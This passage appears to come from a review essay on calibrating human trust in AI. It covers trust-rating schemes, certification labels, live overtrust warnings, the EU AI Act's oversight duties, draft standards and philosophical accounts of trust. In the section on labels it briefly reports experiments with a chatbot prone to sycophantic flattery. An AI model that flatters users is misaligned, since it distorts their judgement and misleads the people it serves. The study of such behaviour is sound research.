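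The Pentagon's other guidance from that year treats calibrated trust as something to test but doesn't settle how to score it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), published in February, lists calibrated trust among the areas where testing will be critical to avoid costly rework. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), published in September, treats trustworthiness as easier to measure objectively than trust, because trust varies from person to person. It asks testers to find out when a system works, when it fails and when nobody can be sure, and to check whether its displays give operators, commanders and maintainers the information they need. It leaves military leaders to manage differences between individual soldiers through education and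 training.

Two years after CaTE's launch, the same guidebook still described the department's models and measures for teams of humans and autonomous systems as "not yet comprehensive or mature". It also advises against building policy around specific metrics, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. That advice is about technology policy in general, but it also applies to trust. If the Army fielded a weapon only when its operators averaged 4 out of 5 on a trust scale, a contractor could reach that score by praising the weapon during training, without improving it.

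It is unclear whether CaTE was still active in 2026. The latest publication under its name appears to be *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI* (Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues, August 2025), a guide about preparing data for AI systems, not users' trust. Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission* reports that the Pentagon has renewed its contract with the university to run the Software Engineering Institute for another five years, but that contract covers the whole institute and doesn't guarantee money for CaTE. Mezzacappa and colleagues were counting on "future funding" to finish interpreting what they had recorded from the soldiers.

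## Do labels, ratings and live warnings match trust to quality?

CaTE studied soldiers who spent days or weeks with a machine. Most people who use AI get no such training and depend on what a vendor or auditor tells them about it. Several groups have tried to standardise that information. An expert can rate the system, an auditor can award it a label, or software can monitor people as they use it and warn them when they seem to trust it too much. For any of these to improve calibration, the rating, label or warning has to depend on how good the system is, and people have to adjust their trust in response.

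### Rating how much is known

Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*, propose a scoring sheet for AI systems. Most of the team works at Sandia and Los Alamos, two US national laboratories. An expert who knows the system names a user and a task, then rates the system from level 1 to level 4 on each of five dimensions. Level 1 means that nobody has addressed the dimension, level 2 that developers have taken basic steps, and level 3 that they have analysed it systematically. Level 4 requires comprehensive work that also considers how people and the system perform together. To reach a level, a system must meet all of that level's criteria.

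Steinmetz and colleagues tried the sheet on ChatGPT and PhaseNet. They considered ChatGPT as a source of answers about nuclear science for an analyst who checks compliance with non-proliferation agreements. It ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced. PhaseNet is a model that detects the arrival of earthquake waves in seismic recordings, and they considered its use on data from Italy.

| Dimension | What the expert considers | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
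|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | How well anybody knows the system's performance on this task | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | Whether developers have measured systematic errors and the effect of changed conditions | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | Whether users can understand the outputs and experts can inspect the mechanism | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | Protection against misuse, tampering and leaks | 2 | 1 |
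| Usability | The interface, documentation and training | 3 | 1 |

ChatGPT got only level 2 for performance because its test results came from general benchmarks. The only public set of nuclear science questions had 100 items, and nobody had used it to establish how well ChatGPT would do on the analyst's task. PhaseNet got level 3 because researchers had tested it on Italian earthquakes and estimated its recall (the share of real wave arrivals it finds) at 0.80 ± 0.05.

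The dimension measures how well people know a system's performance, so this result doesn't mean that PhaseNet is better at its job than ChatGPT. Steinmetz and colleagues state that a high level does "not necessarily" mean high performance. If careful tests showed that a skin diagnosis tool was right half the time, it could reach level 3, while an excellent tool that nobody had tested would stay at level 1. Safety and usability levels, however, depend partly on the system's actual features, such as guardrails or an intuitive interface, so a user can't read all five scores in the same way.

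A seismologist deciding how far to trust PhaseNet needs its performance figure of 0.80 more than its level 3 rating. The rating helps the seismologist judge how firmly to believe the 0.80. Steinmetz and colleagues intend people to see the ratings alongside performance figures, which avoids the worst misreading, mistaking a well-studied but poor system for a good one.

They report no experiment in which users saw the ratings and then decided how much to trust a system. They also give no figures on whether two experts would award the same levels, and they concede that the criteria are somewhat subjective. Their evidence that the model works is that they found it "tremendously useful" in conversations about trust.

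Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe a draft transparency standard that IEEE later published as IEEE 7001. The draft sets separate transparency levels, from 0 to 5, for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For a robot's user, level 1 requires a manual, level 2 an interactive simulation, level 3 a function that explains what the robot just did, and level 4 a function that answers "what would you do if" questions. The draft leaves level 5 undefined for users. For accident investigators, it requires a recording device at level 1 and, by level 4, a log of the reasons for the robot's main decisions.

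Keeping the groups apart avoids a problem in the maturity model. ChatGPT scored 1 for transparency there because OpenAI keeps its weights private, even though it could explain its answers on request. An engineer may want the weights, but an analyst could do little with them.

Under IEEE 7001, an assessor checks only that the required feature is present, not whether users understand the system. Winfield and colleagues illustrate this with RoboTED, an imaginary robot teddy bear that children and their parents might trust too much. It earns levels 1 and 2 for users because it comes with a manual that explains the risk and an online visual guide, and it would earn them even if no parent opened the manual. Under the maturity model, by contrast, a system can't reach level 4 for transparency until someone has tested users' understanding of it.

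A product complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so Winfield and colleagues warn that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading. They also worry that transparency may cause over-confidence, and cite a study in which explanations did so. By contrast, IEEE SA's own article on the published standard, *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, predicts "greater overall trust" once society is assured that designs are transparent. Greater trust would be a bad result where a transparent system performs poorly.

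### What labels do to trust

Few people will read a five-part rating, which is an argument for a simple label like those on organic food. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested the Digital Trust Label, which a Swiss foundation had developed for digital services in general. Auditors award it based on 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

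The researchers interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each survey participant chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music. They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and then rated both uses again as if the AI had it. Average trust rose from 49.37 to 58.49 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.72 to 73.29 for the low-stakes ones.

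Some of that increase may have come from the study's design. Everybody gave ratings first without the label and then with it, and nobody gave a second set without it, so participants could easily guess what the researchers expected. The label's owner contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the cost of the sample but had no role in the design or analysis.

The AI systems were imaginary, so there was no right amount of trust to compare with the ratings. The label might justify more confidence in how a company handles data, but it gives no accuracy figures. Some interviewees warned that a label without such figures could lead to "blind trust". One wanted to know whether the AI had been right 99% of the time or only 80%.

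De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, tested labels for AI systems by showing them to some people and not to others. Their first two experiments used MyJob, a fictional system that screens job applications. In the first, with 128 people, a simple label raised trust in MyJob's competence by 0.95 points on a scale from 1 to 7. In the second, with 232 people, the simple label raised it by 2.06 points, and a label that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI, without showing how well MyJob met any of them, raised it by 2.63.

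The third experiment involved 846 people, nearly all living in the UK, and found similar effects for high and low stakes. It also tested how labels affect ratings of unlabelled products. Two groups were given the same description of an unlabelled system. People who had already seen a different system with a label rated the unlabelled one 3.92 for competence, while people who had seen no labels rated it 4.21.

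Other experiments have found weaker effects. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an adviser. Some were told that an agency had certified their automated adviser, and others that it had passed formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program behaves in a certain way for every possible input, not just those tested. Neither assurance affected trust much, but news that one investment had succeeded or failed affected it substantially.

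This looks like bad calibration, because one investment is poor evidence about an adviser. But the proof covered only whether the adviser considered customers' preferences, so someone who wanted good returns had some reason to be unimpressed. Tausch and colleagues also review earlier work with mixed results, including a 2024 study that found no effect from AI certification labels. That study's explanation was that labels raise trust only up to a point, after which further reassurance adds nothing.

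Wording alone can change some attitudes. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for car AI that used one of the two words. Compared with "reliable", "trustworthy" didn't significantly change judgements of particular driving scenarios, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent.

Labels can also lower trust without necessarily lowering reliance. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* reports a 2026 experiment with 2,610 people and a chatbot prone to flattery.

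*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three labels for an AI adviser with no label. A plain notice that the adviser was an AI had no measurable effect. A notice about its sycophancy and another about the possible impact on users each lowered trust in the adviser's performance by 0.11 standard deviations, a very small amount. The labels had limited effect on how far the adviser swayed people.

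In all these experiments, the researchers changed what people read about a system while its real quality stayed the same or did not exist. The results can show that a label changes trust, but not that it brings trust closer to the right level. Suppose one skin tool is right 80% of the time and another 50%, and a doctor who can't tell them apart expects 65% from both. If a label on both tools raises the doctor's expectation to 74%, the error falls from 15 points to 6 for the good tool but rises to 24 for the poor one, so the average error is still 15 points.

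If only the good tool has the label, the effect on unlabelled products becomes useful. The doctor might expect 74% from the labelled tool and 60% from the other, which gives errors of 6 and 10 points. Testing whether people respond this way requires an experiment that varies both label and quality, as *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) did by showing 81 people true and false texts under different labels.

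### Vendors and auditors

Vendors have little reason to want a label that matches trust to quality. They apply for labels to sell products, so they benefit most from one that raises trust a lot and is easy to get. The results from de Almeida and colleagues strengthen this objection. A list of principles made MyJob's label more persuasive, although the list gave no evidence about MyJob, and labelled products made unlabelled ones look worse. The researchers describe labels as a possible competitive advantage and note that slow or biased certification would make the effect on unlabelled products more harmful. For example, a small company with a good product could lose customers while it waited for an audit.

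The usual reply comes from signalling theory, which studies how a seller who knows a product's quality can convince a buyer who doesn't. Whatever the vendor's motives, a label is informative if good products are much more likely to get it than poor ones. Suppose there are 100 good tools and 100 poor ones, and an independent auditor passes 90% of the good tools and 10% of the poor ones. If every vendor applies, 90 good tools and 10 poor ones get the label, so a buyer can be 90% sure that a labelled tool is good. If the auditor instead passes all 200 tools for a fee, the buyer can be only 50% sure.

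The absence of a label is harder to interpret. If every vendor applies to the strict auditor, only 10% of the unlabelled tools are good. If vendors submit only half of the good tools and half of the bad ones, that share rises to 37% (55 of 150). Scharowski and colleagues point out that as long as labels are voluntary, nobody can tell whether an unlabelled product failed its audit or never had one.

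Labels also go out of date. Suppose updates turn 30 of the 90 good labelled tools into poor ones. The label is then correct for only 60 of the 100 tools. If the auditor finds those 30 and withdraws their labels, the label is correct for 60 of the remaining 70, or 86%. The Digital Trust Label lasts three years, with two audits in that period. Those audits could catch some of the decline if the auditors can withdraw the label, but an AI product may change many times between audits.

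The public seems to understand the need for independence. When Scharowski and colleagues asked survey participants who should award a label, 49% named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) found more mixed views in interviews about AI labels. Some interviewees preferred self-certification, while one found things more trustworthy with "a university stamp".

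Independent auditing can be difficult because companies may refuse to show outsiders their trade secrets. Somebody also has to police the label, since some manufacturers put even the European CE mark on products that don't meet the required standards.

Strict auditing would make a label a good guide to which product to buy, but the label would not help a doctor decide when to overrule the product. A skin tool that is right on 96% of sharp photographs and 32% of blurred ones would carry the same label for both.

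### Warnings during use

Live monitoring could in principle fill that gap, because software can respond to each answer as it comes. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimates both how trustworthy it is and how much its user trusts it. CRiDiT stands for Computational Risk-Sensitive biDirectional Trust. Both estimates run from 0 to 1, and the software subtracts one from the other:

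gap = estimated trust − estimated trustworthiness

If the gap exceeds a threshold, the software classes the user as overtrusting and displays the warning "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." If the gap is equally far below zero, it classes the user as undertrusting and displays a message that they can rely on the system. The threshold was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring, intended to give earlier warnings for riskier work.

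The estimate of trust starts from a questionnaire. After each chatbot answer, participants accept or reject it and rate their own confidence, the answer's reliability and predictability, and how critical the task is. The decision to accept or reject gets 84.5% of the weight and the ratings get 15.5%, so the estimate mostly measures reliance. Someone who checks an answer, finds it correct and accepts it will seem more trusting, even if they still doubt the system.

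Ding and colleagues did not reverse the questionnaire's scores for privacy concern and risk aversion, so a participant who worries more about privacy starts with a higher trust score.

The estimate of trustworthiness starts at 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test. A hidden human observer, who could insert flaws into the chatbot's answers or have it correct them, then records each event as positive or negative and gives it a severity from 0 to 1. The software converts each record into three amounts that add up to 1: belief that the system is trustworthy, belief that it is untrustworthy, and an undecided part. It combines these with the earlier evidence and divides any conflict between the two sides in proportion to their strength. The estimate is the belief that the system is trustworthy plus half of the undecided part.

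These formulas lower the estimate from 0.925 to about 0.73 after a first flaw with a severity of 1, and to about 0.80 after a first flaw with a severity of 0. Whether the observer records a flaw at all therefore affects the estimate more than how serious the flaw is. Ding and colleagues chose the formulas' starting values by judgement during pilot runs and have not validated them.

One participant without legal training, working on a legal task, produced these figures:

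| Step | What happened | Estimated trust | Estimated trustworthiness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The session began | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 |
| 3 | The observer recorded a flaw | 0.658 | 0.730 | −0.072 |
| 4 | The participant reported more trust | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 |
| 5 | The observer recorded a second flaw | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 |
| 6 | The participant reacted to it | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 |

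The gap at step 5 is large partly because of timing. The software lowers its estimate of trustworthiness before the participant has seen the flawed answer, so even a perfectly alert person would seem to overtrust the system for one step.

Ding and colleagues ran 15 such sessions, totalling 144 steps. All 15 began with the participant classed as undertrusting, because no questionnaire score came near 0.925. But a general knowledge test provides little evidence about how well a chatbot analyses a legal dispute, and participants had good reason to withhold trust before they had seen any answers. If a vendor started the estimate from a flattering benchmark, its product would prompt customers to trust it more.

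The gap passed the threshold on 103 of the 144 steps, or 72%, which is far too often for a warning to stand out. It passed least often in the legal sessions, which had the strictest threshold, because the gaps there were smaller. When participants seemed to overtrust the system and the written warning appeared on its own, their trust score stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps.

Other responses seemed to do better, though much of the difference came from how the gap was calculated. When the chatbot corrected a flawed answer for a participant who trusted it too much, the gap narrowed all six times. Each correction counted as positive evidence and raised the estimate of trustworthiness, so the gap could narrow without the participant becoming more careful. In three of the six cases, the participant's trust also rose. Explanations that only added background raised trust on three of the four steps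 where participants trusted the chatbot too much, and narrowed the gap on one.

Ding and colleagues present all this as a test of the software, not of its effect on people. The observer chose when to intervene, often after trust had dropped, so the sessions can't show what any warning caused. The software also didn't check the chatbot's answers against a ground truth. For the next version, the researchers want to replace the observer with automatic monitoring and to start from evidence about the task. They also suggest tasks in which people choose between options of known quality, so that choosing the worse option would clearly be the person's mistake.

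## What does European law require, and who carries the burden?

Labels and live warnings are mostly voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, will make some information about AI systems and some human supervision compulsory. The duties that matter most for users' trust apply to "high-risk" systems, which include regulated products, their safety components, and systems used in sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites an official estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the European market are high-risk.

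The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. If a hospital buys a tool that diagnoses skin conditions, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

### Accuracy figures and human oversight

Article 13 of the Act requires the provider to give deployers instructions that state how accurate the system is, by what measure, and which known or foreseeable circumstances could affect its accuracy. These instructions resemble the notice that would help a doctor use the skin tool well ("96% on sharp photographs, 32% on blurred ones"), but the article doesn't expressly require a separate figure for each circumstance. A vendor might argue that "80% accurate; image quality may affect performance" was enough, and a doctor who read that would not know to ignore the tool on blurred photographs.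 The instructions also go to the hospital, which has to pass them on to the doctor.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", in the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override it or stop the system. These requirements apply only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

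When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the article also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. This rule governs what people do, unlike the clause on automation bias, which covers what they are in a position to know. Neither article sets a level of trust for users to reach or a maximum rate of overreliance.

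None of these duties is binding yet. The EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law of 8 July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas, such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The skin tool would probably fall under the later date, because product safety law covers medical software. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14, according to *Article 14*, an online edition checked against the official consolidated version.

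### Draft standards for oversight

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The Act's requirements are general, and the EU relies on harmonised standards to turn them into something an engineer can follow. The European Commission requests a standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which draft it and put it out for comment. If the EU then publishes it in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity". Authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless somebody shows otherwise. Providers may comply in another way, but then they have to show for themselves that the system meets those requirements.

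The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, describes slow progress on the standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. The first harmonised standard under the Act, on how providers manage quality, appeared in October 2026. The others, including the one on oversight, were still in development.

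The human oversight standard was originally part of a single draft, prEN 18229-1, which also covered logging and transparency. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), still referred to that draft in December 2025, but the committee has since split it into three. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the enquiry draft of May 2026, is still numbered prEN 18229-1 but covers only logging. Transparency is now Part 2, as StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page shows, and human oversight is Part 3. Germany's standards body published the draft of Part 3 in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

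According to the contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), Part 3 sorts oversight into reviewing decisions afterwards, stepping in when an alert sounds, and watching continuously. It has clauses on how quickly a person must react, on overload, and on what to do when nobody could intervene in time, which was close to the Patriot crew's situation. It also lists controls a person may need, such as ways to disregard, override or reverse an output, or to bring the system to a safe state.

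Clause 5.5.2, "Testing for automation bias", is the closest thing in the European drafts to a test of users' reliance. It might require the provider to give people wrong answers and count how many they accept, or only to check that a warning appears on the screen. The contents list doesn't show which. It mentions no pass mark, and no heading refers to measuring users' trust. This clause and another on awareness of automation bias together take up less than a page.

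The details of that clause matter because of the presumption of conformity. If the final standard requires only a warning, a provider that displays one will be presumed to have met this part of Article 14, even if most users ignore the warning. If the standard requires an experiment with a pass mark, Europe will have something like a standard for appropriate reliance, though perhaps one that covers only overreliance. A doctor who rejected every answer from the skin tool would pass any test for automation bias, but would diagnose 60 of 100 patients correctly instead of 80.

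DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists an international draft on the same subject from ISO and its sister organisation IEC, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, which was open for comment until February 2026. Its title describes it as "guidance for human oversight of AI systems", and guidance normally recommends things instead of requiring them. It would not give providers a presumption of conformity in Europe unless the EU adopted it as a harmonised standard.

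### Acceptable risk and deserved trust

The Commission wanted the Act to increase trust as well as safety. In a 2020 policy paper, it described a lack of trust as a main factor holding back the use of AI, and proposed an "ecosystem of trust" to give citizens the confidence to use it. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the Commission's 2021 proposal then took a shortcut by treating an AI system as trustworthy if experts judged its risks acceptable.

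Acceptable risk is different from trustworthiness. Suppose that one skin tool is right for 80 patients in 100 and another for 95, and that the risks of both are acceptable. Both may go on sale, but the second deserves more trust. Calibrated trust is a matter of degree, so it needs more than a yes-or-no judgement about whether a risk is acceptable. Laux and colleagues add that trustworthiness has to be maintained through repeated checks and accountability, so nobody can establish it once and for all before a product goes on sale.

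They also object to who decides what is acceptable. That is partly a value judgement, and the proposal left much of it to the providers, who want to sell their systems. Providers of many high-risk systems could choose to assess themselves. When an outside body did the assessment, the provider would pay for it and could often choose the body, which gave assessors a reason to be lenient.

Their most relevant point for calibration is that official reassurance can raise trust without improving the system. They describe an experiment by Naomi Aoki, who asked people in Japan about care plans for nursing patients. More people preferred a plan prepared with AI to one prepared without it if she assured them that a human was still involved in the decision. Their preference is sensible if the human catches mistakes, but people might respond the same way if the human approved every plan without reading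 it. A provider could then gain trust by adding an overseer who did nothing.

Laux and colleagues were writing about the proposed Act, and their evidence on how Europeans would react was thin. The nine empirical papers they reviewed on citizens' trust in public institutions that use AI had no participants from the EU. The final Act still requires providers to reduce the remaining risks to an acceptable level. It also requires them to monitor their systems after sale, which partly provides the continuous checking that Laux and colleagues wanted. Article 13 requires accuracy figures, so a deployer gets more than a yes or no. The objection applies most strongly to people who never see those figures, such as the hospital's patients.

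### Proving automation bias in court

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only one, and doesn't mention that people can also distrust an algorithm that is more accurate than they are. Laux and Ruschemeier found little in the Act's history to explain the choice, but suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human errors to errors that come from deferring to machines.

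This may give providers an incentive to make people too cautious about relying on AI. A vendor that fills its screens with warnings looks careful, but if doctors then reject good advice, the harm falls on the hospital and its patients.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that providers must check whether their oversight measures work, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They reject the reading that a provider can meet its duty to enable awareness of automation bias just by adding a sentence about it to the manual. If overseers still follow the machine blindly, that could be evidence that the provider has broken the law, for which the Act allows substantial fines.

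Proving it would be difficult, because one bad decision rarely shows that somebody was biased. Suppose, in an invented example, that the skin tool gives wrong answers for 100 patients. Doctors would misdiagnose 40 of them working alone and 70 using the tool. If the wrong advice never prevented a misdiagnosis, it caused 30 of the 70. But a court usually considers a single patient's case, and the odds are 40 to 30 that the doctor would have made that mistake anyway.

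An experiment could reveal the pattern across many cases, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-enacting a workplace for a lawsuit would usually be too expensive. They therefore think courts will have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers knew about automation bias or search the system's logs for decisions made too quickly. A doctor who approved 50 diagnoses in two minutes, for example, would have trouble claiming to have checked them.

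A court also needs to know the right answer, and sometimes people don't agree on one. In a hiring example that Laux and Ruschemeier borrow, a provider regards its system as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, a ratio of 75%, so it fails the provider's test. But inviting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 100%, and a supervisor might reasonably see no unfairness in the list. European discrimination law has relied more on context than on a fixed statistic. If the supervisor accepts the list, it is hard to call that automation bias without first settling what fairness requires.

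The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly argues that there are no clear standards for when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise their own automation bias. It adds that experience with data protection law suggests such requirements are especially hard to test.

Data protection law, however, has a rule that depends on how people actually use a machine's output. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the European Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender's final choice depends decisively on it, even when a human formally makes that choice. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight duties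 and still fall under this restriction. The rule doesn't measure whether reliance is appropriate, though, because a loan officer who follows an excellent score for good reasons may depend on it as decisively as one who follows it without thinking.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the harmonised standards to require providers, and ideally deployers, to follow current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. The best method would be to test every oversight arrangement with real people. They doubt that lawmakers would require such expensive testing for all high-risk systems, and suggest a cheaper checklist reviewed by psychologists. A checklist would be easier to enforce, but it could show only that a provider had taken the recommended steps.

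Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and a provider may decide for itself that a system in a sensitive area is not high-risk, for instance because it only assists a human who has already made an assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is a danger in this situation, since the human may give way to the machine.

### Trust in the institutions behind AI

All of this concerns people who know they are working with an AI system. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that most of the public are in a different position. A patient doesn't choose the hospital's diagnostic software and may never learn it exists. People in this position can't assess each of the many systems that affect them, or punish a bad one by refusing to use it.

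Knowles and Richards compare this with how people trust other complicated institutions. A patient trusts a doctor in a white coat without checking the doctor's exam results, because they believe somebody licenses doctors and strikes off the bad ones. In their theory, such trust depends on recognisable signs of good practice, rules with visible penalties, and officials with enough power to enforce them. They think the public distrusts AI mainly because these structures are missing, not because people fail to understand the technology.

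Knowles and Richards want companies to document their systems for expert auditors. Other researchers have compared such documents to nutrition labels on food, but Knowles and Richards doubt that the public could interpret them. Auditors would need agreed measures and a collection of past rulings on which systems were acceptable, like court precedents. Knowles and Richards also want regulators to announce when they find a harmful system and remove it. They suggest that explaining an AI's inner workings to the public could reduce trust, because it implies that people must check the system themselves.

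The paper is theoretical and doesn't test its argument on people. It also shifts the calibration problem to the regulator, because the public would have to judge whether the regulator deserved trust. A regulator could look effective by publicising penalties for a few small companies while missing worse failures elsewhere. Still, one regulator is easier to monitor than hundreds of systems, and journalists, courts and parliaments can help. On the paper's account, Europeans have some reason to withhold trust for now, because the main duties for high-risk systems don't yet apply and most of the standards are unfinished.

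The argument applies less well to the doctor, who knows which tool she is using and has to decide whether to accept its answer for a particular patient. An auditor's approval helps her with that decision no more than a label would.

### Who should do the work?

Asking the doctor to calibrate her trust can look like a way of blaming her for somebody else's product. She can be blamed for trusting the tool too much if she follows it when it is wrong, or too little if she overrules it when it is right. In both cases, the vendor can cite the manual in its defence. The Army board's finding against the Patriot's tactical director shows how easily the last person involved can get the blame.

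Ben Green developed this objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a 2022 paper that Laux and Ruschemeier cite. Green argued that people generally cannot oversee algorithms as such policies require. The policies therefore create a false sense of security and let vendors and government agencies escape responsibility for faulty systems.

The AI Act puts the legal duties on the provider (Articles 13 and 14) and the deployer (Article 26), not on the individual overseer. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. A doctor would have duties under the Act only if she were the deployer herself, for example in her own practice. But Laux and Ruschemeier show that this division of responsibility doesn't match the causes of automation bias.

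| Party | Main duty under these articles | Causes of overreliance within its control |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Supply accuracy information and a system that people can oversee | Interface, instructions, how the system presents its output |
| Deployer | Assign competent, trained and supported overseers | Workload, time pressure, training, working environment |
| Overseer | None | Some control over attention, little over tiredness or workload |

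The law mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, although the deployer controls many of its causes. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should also have to raise awareness of it, as far as they control those causes. They regard this as a plausible reading of Article 26, but no court has to accept it.

The best reply to the objection is that a standard can put the burden of proof on the companies. It could require a provider to show, before selling the skin tool, that doctors who use it reject most of its wrong answers and accept most of its right ones. If they don't, the provider would have to change the tool or its interface, not just tell doctors to be more careful. Green's own proposal similarly requires a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned, before adopting it. The public would then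 have a say in whether to approve it.

Part 3 of the European standard could work this way, since BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes it as intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. But a provider can test only the conditions it knows about. If its trial gave rested doctors two minutes for each photograph and a hospital allows 20 seconds, the results may not hold at that hospital. The standard would have to require the provider to state its trial conditions, and the hospital would have to keep to them or run its own trial.

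## Can trust be set to a chosen level?

The AI Act doesn't specify how much users should trust a system. Several philosophical accounts of trust suggest that no rule could usefully do so, because people can't raise or lower their trust on command. Some automation researchers, including one who co-wrote the standard review of calibrated trust, have reached a similar view through different reasoning. These arguments weaken the case for some kinds of standard more than for others.

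### Goodwill and machines

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what else it requires. For Annette Baier, whose 1986 paper shaped the modern discussion, it requires an expectation of goodwill. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* illustrates her distinction between trust and reliance with a lecturer who leaves for class whenever a colleague walks past the door at five to twelve. If the colleague doesn't appear one day, the lecturer is disappointed but has no grounds for complaint. The lecturer would feel betrayed if the colleague had promised to knock and didn't. Karen Jones later added that when we trust people, we expect them to respond to the fact that we are counting on them.

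Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies these accounts to AI. Extended to a standard for calibrated trust, the argument is:

1. Trusting someone includes expecting them to act out of goodwill, or because they recognise what they owe.
2. An AI system feels no goodwill, and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does.
3. So people can rely on an AI system but can't properly trust it.
4. So a standard for how much to trust AI sets a level for an attitude that nobody should have.

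Ryan borrows an example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal penalties. The women can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but they don't trust him. Ryan argues that theorists who define trust as nothing more than this sort of prediction are describing reliance, and proposes replacing "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

The premise that trust requires goodwill is doubtful even for people. The philosopher Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor for their professionalism without expecting goodwill. That example doesn't show that machines can be trusted, because a doctor has duties and can answer for breaking them. But in *Trustworthy AI*, Simion and Kelp object that people ordinarily say they trust a well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old wreck. If nobody can trust a car, a theory of trust has to explain why this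 mistake is so common. On their alternative account, as *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) summarises it, an agent is trustworthy if it is disposed to meet its obligations. An AI system's obligations come from its functions, meaning what its designers intended it to do and what it has a history of doing successfully. Goodwill can add to trustworthiness but isn't necessary.

A standards committee doesn't have to settle this dispute. If Ryan is right that "trust" is the wrong word, the committee could write "expected accuracy" instead. A doctor who expects 95% accuracy from a skin tool that achieves 80% makes the same mistake under either term, with the same consequences for patients. Calling her attitude "reliance" would blur the distinction between what she expects of the tool and how she uses it.

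Ryan's worry about responsibility is more convincing. If a company calls its product trustworthy, users may blame the product for failures the company should answer for. They may also expect loyalty or concern from a chatbot that can have neither. A standard for calibrated trust could treat that expectation as an error to correct, just like an inflated estimate of accuracy.

### Trust in a contract

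Engineers can use a narrower notion of trust that leaves out goodwill. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in terms of a contract, meaning a particular thing the system is supposed to do. A person trusts the system to keep the contract if they think it can and accept the risk that it won't. The contract might be to diagnose skin conditions correctly, to protect patients' data or to treat people of different races equally, and a person may trust a system with one of these but not another. The researchers chose the word partly because it implies an obligation on the developer, which partly answers Ryan's worry.

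Their definition applies only when the user thinks of the system as having something like intentions. They suggest calling trust in other machines "reliance". The condition concerns how the user sees the machine, so it doesn't require the machine to have any goodwill.

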